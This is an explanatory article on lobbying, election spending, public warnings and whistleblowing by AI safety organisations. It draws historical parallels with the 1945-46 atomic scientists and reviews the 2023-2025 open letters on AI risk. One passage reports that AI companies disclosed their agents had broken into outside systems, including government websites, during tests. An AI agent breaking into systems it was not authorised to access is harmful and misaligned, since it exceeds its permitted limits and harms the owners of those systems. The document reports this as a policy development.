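# Lobbying, public warnings and whistleblowing by AI safety organisations

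## What an AI safety organisation can do to influence policy or raise an alarm

An AI safety organisation is one whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI train some of the most capable AI models and present safety as part of their purpose. Other organisations, sometimes with a handful of staff, test other people's models, study the risks, or campaign for laws. A developer can change its own conduct, but to have a wider effect it has to influence a government or a rival company, which a non-profit has to do from the start.

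An AI safety organisation can lobby, which means arguing for a particular law or decision directly with the people who make it. It can also spend money on elections or warn the public. People inside a company can act as whistleblowers by disclosing what they have seen there, with or without an organisation's support.

### What developers know and officials do not

A company that trains an AI model knows what data it used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but much of this information never leaves the company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence for policymakers, lists this imbalance between companies and outsiders among the main obstacles to managing the risks. It also notes that leading developers have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public.

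The imbalance is worst for models that a company uses only in-house, because outside users, researchers and journalists can't examine them and report problems as they do with models on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast this with two older industries. Government inspectors work inside US nuclear plants with live monitoring data, and drug companies must hand over trial protocols and results before and during testing. In AI, most disclosure duties begin when a company releases something. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, does cover internal use, but companies write their own risk summaries and the state has no independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which regulators need information to oversee these systems but can't compel companies to provide it unless they already have oversight.

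*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a worst case in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. A US executive order now provides for a security review of frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* raises doubts about whether that review will follow published thresholds and fixed timelines or be left to discretion, which tends to depend on personal connections.

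Developers don't fully understand their models either. Current tests do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release, and researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. So someone who brings a warning out of an AI company may have some worrying test results and a judgement about them, but nothing close to proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem for officials an "evidence dilemma". Acting early on thin evidence can produce a useless or harmful rule, while waiting for better evidence can leave people exposed to the harm.

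### Lobbying, election money, warnings and whistleblowing

The options differ in who speaks, to whom, with what information and under whose name.

| Option | Who speaks | To whom | With what information | Under whose name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | An organisation or a lobbyist it hires | Legislators, their staff, officials | Arguments, expertise, draft wording; its own confidential facts if it chooses | The organisation's |
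| Election spending | A political committee | Voters | The case for or against a candidate | The committee's, which may tell voters little about the donors |
| Public warning | Anyone | The public and the press | Opinions, and facts that are not confidential | The signer's |
| Whistleblowing | An insider | A manager, a regulator or the public | Inside knowledge of wrongdoing or danger | The insider's own, or nobody's |

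The boundaries between these activities are somewhat unclear. For example, WeConservePA's *Lobbying Rules and 501(c)3 Organizations* includes urging other people to contact legislators in its definition of lobbying under non-profit law. A campaign group that emails its supporters asking them to contact legislators about a bill is therefore lobbying for tax purposes, even if its own staff never contact a legislator.

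Whistleblowing differs from a public warning in that it discloses information that isn't public. A researcher who resigns and says publicly that AI could end in catastrophe is giving a warning, but giving a regulator unpublished test results would be whistleblowing. A company can try to prevent either by contract. A nondisclosure agreement covers secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company at all, so it can stop a former employee from repeating even criticism that newspapers have already published.

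### Why an organisation cannot blow the whistle

Whistleblower laws exist to stop employers from punishing people who report them. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the core case, in which an employee notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the employer retaliates, the employee can sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or the old job back. These protections don't fit a company such as Anthropic, because it has no employer that could fire it.

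Some whistleblower rules explicitly exclude organisations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, runs a programme that pays for tips, but under its rules a whistleblower "must be an individual" (text at FindLaw), so a company is not eligible. Rule-makers could change this. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) propose that new statutes cover outside firms that assess AI risks, along with those firms' employees, and protect "persons" instead of "individuals". In US federal law a "person" can be a company, and Ganz and Koch cite the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, as precedent.

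Even as things stand, an organisation has quite a lot it can do short of blowing the whistle itself.

An AI safety organisation can make disclosure safer for its own staff, starting by publishing a policy on how to raise a concern and what happens next. In July 2025, when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, began urging AI companies to publish such policies, OpenAI was the only frontier company that had done so, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). AIWI told the news site Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

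It can also report another company using only public documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, compared what OpenAI had promised with what it had published, and accused it of breaking SB 53, which obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in its framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, but conceded that its own wording was "ambiguous". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both readings.

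Third, an organisation can pay for or advise on somebody else's disclosure. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* gives $20,000 to $200,000 as the common range for legal fees in a retaliation case, not counting lost income, and lists three bodies that help. LASST gives legal advice and grants specifically for AI safety cases. Psst.org and The Signals Network can also help with living costs and security, and Psst.org tries to match workers with similar concerns so they can come forward together.

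Finally, a developer can publish its own failures. In September 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such an admission reaches officials quickly and needs no whistleblower. But where no law forces disclosure, the company decides what to admit and when.

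### Who can use which option

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have the most options. They can lobby with facts that nobody else has, pay for election work within the rules, and publish or withhold their own test results. They also have the clearest conflict of interest, because any rule they help write will also bind their competitors. The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules to suit itself.

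Independent evaluators test developers' models and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off in which third parties free of conflicts of interest have credibility that companies lack, but often don't have the access they need to assess the risk. The developer usually grants that access, so an evaluator with unfavourable findings has to consider whether it will be given access again.

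Research institutes rarely have inside information. They brief officials and publish research, and their influence depends on their reputation. Campaign groups don't have inside information either, and rely on pressure through open letters, formal complaints, advertising and calls to legislators.

Employees know the most about what happens inside an AI company, and they also have the most to lose by raising an alarm. They can take a concern to a manager or a regulator, sign a public letter, or resign and speak out. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Koch founded AIWI, so this account, like the legal guide and the AIWI pages above, comes from people who campaign for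 stronger whistleblower protection.

### American rules on lobbying and election money

A safety group's non-profit type under US tax law determines much of what it can do. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. It may not back candidates, and PolicyRisk's summary of the 2026 rules lists partisan activity as prohibited for every 501(c)(3). It may lobby within limits. By default, the IRS, the US tax authority, considers whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, counting volunteers' time as well as money. There is no fixed threshold.

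A charity that wants a fixed dollar limit on its lobbying can elect a different test, which the IRS describes in *Measuring lobbying activity*. Each year it may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. An institute that spends $5 million a year on those purposes could therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying, made up of $225,000 for the first $1.5 million and $175,000 for the remaining $3.5 million. Only a quarter of that, $100,000, can go on asking the public to press legislators, under the "grassroots" cap that MultiState describes. If a charity exceeds its limits in any year, it owes a 25% tax on the excess, and if it lobbies too much over a four-year period, it may lose its tax exemption.

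Companies have no such limit. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, more than the largest charity using this test can spend in a year without paying the tax. OpenAI spent $1 million and Meta $7.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

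These sums are public because US law requires organisations that do more than minor federal lobbying to file quarterly reports, which also list the topics they lobbied on. Anthropic's topics for early 2026 included "acceptable use policy", the central issue in its dispute with the Pentagon over what the military may do with its models. The topics and totals don't show which position a company argued for. Some of the companies favour more oversight, according to a POGO article, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

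A safety group can set up a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, which may lobby without limit for its cause. It may also do some election work, as long as that does not become its main activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts to it. Some groups run both a charity for research and a 501(c)(4) for campaigning.

Large-scale election spending usually goes through a super PAC, a type of political committee that grew out of court rulings in 2010. A super PAC can take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors, as *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* explains. That guide is published by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers US campaign-finance law. The ban on contractors matters to any AI company that sells directly to the government. A super PAC can spend without limit for or against a candidate,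 but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors, though the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the original source of the money can stay hidden, for example when the named donor is a non-profit.

Both sides of the AI debate use political action committees (PACs). Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026, AI safety PACs had also become major funders, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

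In the European Union, regulators get more of their information through legal duties to report. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must give regulators detailed reports when they put a model on the market, and must also report serious incidents. The EU AI Office runs a whistleblowing channel, which Ganz and Koch's guide calls the first anywhere to specialise in AI. The EU's general whistleblowing directive gives recipients of a disclosure seven days to acknowledge it and three months to give the whistleblower substantive feedback. In the United States, federal protection written specifically for AI whistleblowers was still only a proposal in August 2026.

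### Outputs, outcomes and causes

Meetings with officials, signatures on a letter and newspaper coverage are outputs, which measure effort and attention. Outcomes are changed decisions, such as a bill passing or failing, or a company dropping a contract clause or holding back a model. An outcome that follows an organisation's effort may be unrelated to it.

Events in September 2026 show how hard the last step can be. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about existential risk that went viral, which counts as an output. Later that month OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to slow down, and it put the training of its strongest models on hold, which is clearly a changed decision. On 29 September leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier in the month. Whether the accord counts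 as an outcome depends on what the companies did differently afterwards. In Congress, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Lau and colleagues give a sequence of events, which isn't enough to show whether the resignation caused the pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The companies were disclosing break-ins by their own agents, and Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. Any or all of these might have influenced OpenAI, and the resignation might have mattered mainly by prompting the essay.

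Causal claims are easier to believe when the change closely matches the demand, follows it quickly and has few rival explanations. AIWI credits the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories with getting OpenAI to drop its non-disparagement terms in 2024, and with prompting state protections for AI whistleblowers and proposals for federal ones. The first claim fits these criteria well, since OpenAI dropped the same terms that the press coverage was about. The affair probably contributed to the second result, but LawAI describes other causes, including growing conservative distrust of large technology companies and a California expert group that had made the case for protecting whistleblowers.

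Outsiders cannot always see whether an action had any effect. After the Midas Project's complaint, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell at that point whether the complaint had led to one. This problem is more common with lobbying, because the conversations are private and the people best placed to say whether it worked are the ones who did it.

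## The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1946

The physicists and chemists who built the first atomic bombs are the closest historical precedent for AI researchers who fear what they are building. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret wartime programme, and some of them concluded before the first test that the bomb would start an arms race. They first gave advice in private, without success. After the war they campaigned in public and lobbied Congress, and got part of what they wanted.

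The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already met Roosevelt and Churchill privately in 1944. He urged them to talk to the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the bomb, hoping to prevent a postwar arms race. Churchill thought Bohr ought to be locked up, or at least told that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, told the scientists there. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a group of them then formed a committee under the physicist James Franck and finished a report by 11 June. The committee's seven members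 included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy would preserve the American monopoly on the bomb for a few years at most, because British, French and Soviet physicists already knew the basic science. Buying up the world's uranium would not work either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and almost certainly had some. A bigger stockpile would not make the country safe, because an attacker could hide bombs in American cities and set them off together, and a rival who expected to fall behind would be tempted to strike first. Without a treaty, the only defence they could see was to scatter the country's people and factories so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking.

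Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, which depended on trust. Franck and colleagues argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, because few countries would then believe that the United States wanted to abolish a weapon it had built in secret and used without warning. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations instead, in a desert or on a barren island.

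They also had an argument for readers who thought a treaty was hopeless. Without one, the arms race would begin as soon as the world knew the bomb worked, so the United States should put off even a demonstration and use the time to extend its lead. Optimists and pessimists about diplomacy thus had different reasons to reject a surprise attack. For the pessimists, though, waiting might be a mistake if the public would not pay for further work without a demonstration.

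Franck and his colleagues accepted that the United States might bomb Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. *False Dissenters* (2001) blames Compton for the later belief that the Chicago scientists opposed any use of the bomb, because he attached his own slanted summaries when he forwarded their papers. In mid-June the four physicists who advised the Interim Committee (Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer) favoured direct military use.

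Franck and colleagues predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. Their forecast had no visible effect on the decision to use the bomb against Japan, but it was accurate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard next tried to reach the President. In his draft of 3 July 1945, he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war and called them "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities", as Mitchell recounts in *The First Nuclear Protest*. In a covering letter of 4 July to colleagues at other sites, Szilard wrote that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence. The same day General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, wrote to ask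 Churchill's science adviser how to deal with Szilard, whom the FBI was already following.

The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was milder. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it on 17 July. The signers included the physicist Eugene Wigner and an assistant director, as well as technicians, research assistants and many junior chemists.

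Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to it. Szilard may not have expected much from it. The microbiologist Howard Gest signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he recalls that the aim was to put scientists on record.

The Army also kept two lists of the signers, held in the same archive file, that sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. That's a reasonable guess, but the lists alone don't show what happened to anyone on them.

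### Why neither document reached the public

The Army stamped both documents "SECRET". The Franck Report existed in six copies, each with a notice that showing it to an unauthorised person would break the Espionage Act. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in December 1944 after deciding that Germany was no longer a nuclear threat, and Makhijani reports that officials forbade him to discuss his decision even with colleagues. A wartime leak could also have told Japan about the bomb, so even a scientist who fully agreed with the petition had a good reason to keep quiet.

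Secrecy continued after the war. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, asked the Army to declassify it. The censors demanded eight changes. Some concerned thorium, a possible bomb material, but Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, shows in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that others had no technical content. One deleted sentence stated only that the way the United States first revealed the bomb might be of fateful importance. Wellerstein later deciphered a heavily inked-out line, which expressed the fear that using the bomb without warning would make other nations see America as a new Germany.

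The edited report came out in May 1946 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Rabinowitch had co-founded. It was nine months too late to affect the bombing, but he now wanted it to show Congress and the public that scientists had thought about the politics of the bomb before anyone dropped one.

### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

Most of the atomic scientists at first supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Garisto, who wrote a history of their movement for the American Physical Society. The May-Johnson bill, on the postwar control of atomic energy, did more than the bombings to organise the scientists. Army lawyers had drafted the bill, and Congress received it on 3 October 1945. It proposed a powerful commission of soldiers and civilians, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine for breaches of secrecy.

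Most of the project's leading scientists, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, accepted the bill, though Oppenheimer had misgivings, and many at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos, which Oppenheimer had directed, was divided, but by the end of October all four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Their new Federation of Atomic Scientists had a small office and one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. At its height it had about 3,000 members.

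The scientists wanted civilian control, fewer restrictions on research, and international control of atomic weapons. They talked to the press, testified to committees and found allies in much larger organizations, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation. Some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *The Atomic Age*. But Hiroshima had made the bomb's existence public, so they could now make most of their case without revealing secrets.

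Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement with a civilian commission and a promise to spread scientific information.

In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector, had exposed an atomic spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, writes that Groves wasn't very worried about the ring itself, but that the news wrecked the campaign against secrecy. In April a Senate committee amended the McMahon bill to add a military liaison committee and a strict new category of secret information, "restricted data". The House added FBI checks on staff and a maximum penalty of death for espionage. Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946.

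### What the scientists won, and who deserves the credit

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put atomic energy under five commissioners. The President chose them, the Senate confirmed them, and they could hold no other job. The armed forces kept a good deal of influence. Their liaison committee could appeal decisions to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, who could take them to the President, and the head of the division of military application had to be an active or retired officer. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

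The scientists' strongest claim to success is that they stopped the May-Johnson bill. They opposed that specific bill, and it lost the President's backing within two months. But a senator also held it up in committee, and other legislators had their own objections to military control. Wellerstein calls the scientists "a formidable lobby" but also gives a large part to McMahon, an ambitious newcomer who saw a chance to make atomic energy his issue. EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* goes further, calling McMahon the prime mover of the law. It is harder to assign credit for the final Act, because after the spy scare a Senate committee rewrote much of what the scientists had liked in it.

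The standard histories were written by people with ties to the campaigners or to the Atomic Energy Commission, which the campaigners helped to create. Alice Kimball Smith, whose *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) is the main account of the scientists' movement, had been assistant editor of the *Bulletin*, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Richard Hewlett, co-author of the official history, was the Commission's chief historian. He had access to classified files, but Commission officials could alter his text, according to The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*. In *Scientists in Politics* (1968), the historian Donald Strickland called the movement perhaps the only sustained political activity by scientists as such in world history, which makes it hard to generalise from.

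The scientists got almost nothing they wanted on the bomb itself. The United States used it twice without the specific warning they had asked for, and the arms race followed.

### The failure of international control

In March 1946 a committee under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as technical adviser, gave the State Department a secret plan for a United Nations authority that would control the world's uranium and inspect any plant that used much of it. No country could build bombs under the plan. Truman and his more hawkish advisers disliked it, but after somebody leaked it, the State Department published it. Within weeks people were treating it as American policy, which had not happened with the Franck Report.

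Truman gave the negotiations to the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented a tougher version of the plan in June. Baruch wanted agreed penalties for cheating that no Security Council member could veto, and he wanted the United States to keep its stockpile until the Soviet Union had proved it was not building a bomb. Oppenheimer thought these changes would make the plan fail. The Soviet counter-proposal required the United States to disarm first and left each state to police itself. By September Baruch was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight.

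Some of the scientists blamed Baruch for the plan's failure. Wellerstein is less sure, since the Soviet Union was secretly racing to build its own bomb and Stalin was unlikely to accept inspectors under any version of the plan. He also thinks Baruch raised good questions about enforcement, which later arms treaties had to address. If he's right, better lobbying in Washington would not have saved the plan, because it would still have lacked Soviet consent.

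### The later cost of speaking

Seaborg signed the Franck Report and still went on to chair the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). But a political record was a liability for scientists during the Cold War. Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* uses FBI files to trace how loyalty and security investigations affected them.

The best-known case is Oppenheimer's. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that the scientists had campaigned for, held a security hearing on him and took away his clearance. *Oppenheimer, Unredacted* (Wellerstein, 2015) puts the redacted transcript at some 690,000 words. The hearing is a poor example of punishment for public dissent, though people often cite it as one. Oppenheimer had declined to oppose the bombing of Japanese cities and had backed May-Johnson. The case against him rested on his past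 left-wing associations and on his advice, given from inside the government, against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Private advice therefore carried risks too, and the penalty came years later under a different administration.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 1945 one government owned the laboratories, employed the scientists, kept the work secret and decided what to do with the bomb. The officials who received the Franck Report already knew about the weapon and had largely made up their minds. An AI researcher who briefs a legislator is in a better position, because the legislator may be hearing the facts for the first time and has no product to defend. The failure of private advice in 1945 is therefore weak evidence that private briefings on AI will fail.

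The atomic scientists risked prison for unauthorised disclosure, whereas AI company staff mostly risk losing their jobs and shares and being sued. The staff who issued a statement in July 2026 did not need a military censor's approval.

Commercial competition makes the AI case harder. The McMahon Act made it illegal for anyone but the Commission to own a plant that could produce enough material for a bomb, so no American company could gain by racing ahead of another. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and one that holds back alone may lose both to a rival. They also have a conflict of interest when they lobby for safety rules. The atomic scientists had nothing to sell, but they did have a personal stake. Their one clear victory was over the May-Johnson bill, which would have governed their own work and which many physicists thought threatened their whole discipline.

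The atomic scientists also had the advantage of lobbying Congress after Hiroshima, when nobody doubted that the bomb worked or that it could destroy a city, and senators wanted to hear from the people who understood it. AI researchers who warn of catastrophe are asking for action before any comparable event, based on test results that experts interpret differently. Their evidence is more like what Franck's committee had in June 1945 than what the lobbyists had that November.

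Finally, an atomic bomb needs uranium, which inspectors can track. Franck and colleagues proposed keeping exact records of every pound mined. A trained AI model is a computer file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so similar records would not reveal the copy.

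## The open letters on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, many AI researchers signed at least one of three open letters on the dangers of advanced AI. Unlike the atomic scientists in 1945, AI researchers are free to publish their opinions. An open letter is one of the easiest ways to warn the public, because it requires no inside information or contacts in government, and most signatories risk little by adding their names.

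### The call for a six-month pause

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

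The labs were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with independent experts. The institute also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. It also admitted that pranksters or opponents had added false names after the letter got out early. Its website now shows 31,810 signatures.

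Few of the experts who signed the letter seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two MIT students emailed 143 early signatories that spring and got 37 replies, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small and left out everyone who had refused to sign, but the responses suggest that signing did not necessarily mean agreeing with the text.

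Companies did not pause, and no government imposed the moratorium. A year later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) described companies racing to match or exceed human ability at most cognitive work, with investment in training the best models tripling every year. Peter Reiner, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought the letter had given companies some cover to be cautious and that they had slowed down a little, though he also said nobody could know.

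### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

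The signatories included Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, though their companies were among those the pause letter had asked to stop. No leader of Meta signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that staff verified signatories by email or personal contact, which avoided the trouble with false names.

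According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, its purpose was to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" that many experts took them seriously. A view is common knowledge when the people who hold it also know that the others hold it. A minister can then mention extinction without sounding eccentric. Szilard's petition may have had a similar purpose.

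The sentence contained no specific request, which helps explain how three chief executives could sign it and continue their work. In July 2026, AI company staff issued a statement.

### From the letters to Bletchley and the executive order

Governments did a good deal about AI in the seven months after the pause letter. It is hard to tell how much of it they would have done anyway, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, alarmed both politicians and letter-writers.

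The best-documented link is in Brussels. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the EU's AI Act published a response to the pause letter. They disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised to supplement the Act's rules on particular high-risk uses with rules specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global summit on AI.

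The final Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. Legislators cited the letter within weeks and then kept their promise, which meets two of the tests for a causal claim. But they also wrote that the public's new access to powerful AI had made them reconsider their work, so ChatGPT alone might have led them to the same rules. Their promise was also close to some items on the institute's longer list but far from its main demand.

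In a March 2023 white paper, the British government treated existential risk as high in impact but low in probability and said little more about it. On 24 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). The extinction statement came out six days later, and in June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety.

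A week before the summit, Sunak read out the statement in full (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of these risks. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, but told the public not to lose sleep and declined to "rush to regulate". Von der Leyen had quoted the statement in September, when she proposed an international scientific panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change (von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*).

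So the statement probably helped to make extinction a respectable subject for heads of government. It is less clear whether the statement led to the summit, because three of its most important signatories had already talked to Sunak in private. Outsiders can't separate the effect of that lobbying from the effect of the statement. Sunak also had his own reasons for holding the summit. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* described him as thinking partly of his legacy.

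The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and nobody there agreed to a pause. Sunak announced that AI labs would give governments early access to their models, but Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that there were few details.

The American evidence is weaker. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President powers over industry. The order also required federal agencies to write safety standards and guidance on watermarks, and touched on civil rights, consumer protection and workers' rights.

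*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes Biden's motives for the order without mentioning either letter. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said the film gave Biden "plenty more to worry about".

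ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation. In *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, Diamond writes that the surge of interest in it moved AI "from the margins to a central priority" at the White House, and describes aides demonstrating it to Biden in the Oval Office in early April. The demonstration came only days after the pause letter, but Diamond dates the White House's change of priorities to some weeks before the demonstration. Private briefings are another possible explanation. Reed, who was in charge of AI strategy, hosted Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues that spring (*The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*).

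The order overlaps with the pause letter's list of policies, most obviously on watermarks. But the shared interest in watermarks is poor evidence that the letter influenced the order, because other people had already proposed them, including some of the letter's fiercest critics. Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's interest in watermarks to the fake images.

### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another call, this time to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

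More than 800 public figures had signed the letter by launch day, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the institute's website now lists 134,015 signatures. Bengio and Hinton signed again, and Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists them with five Nobel laureates and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

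No government had enacted such a prohibition by December 2026. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, eleven months after the statement, but several other causes are more likely.

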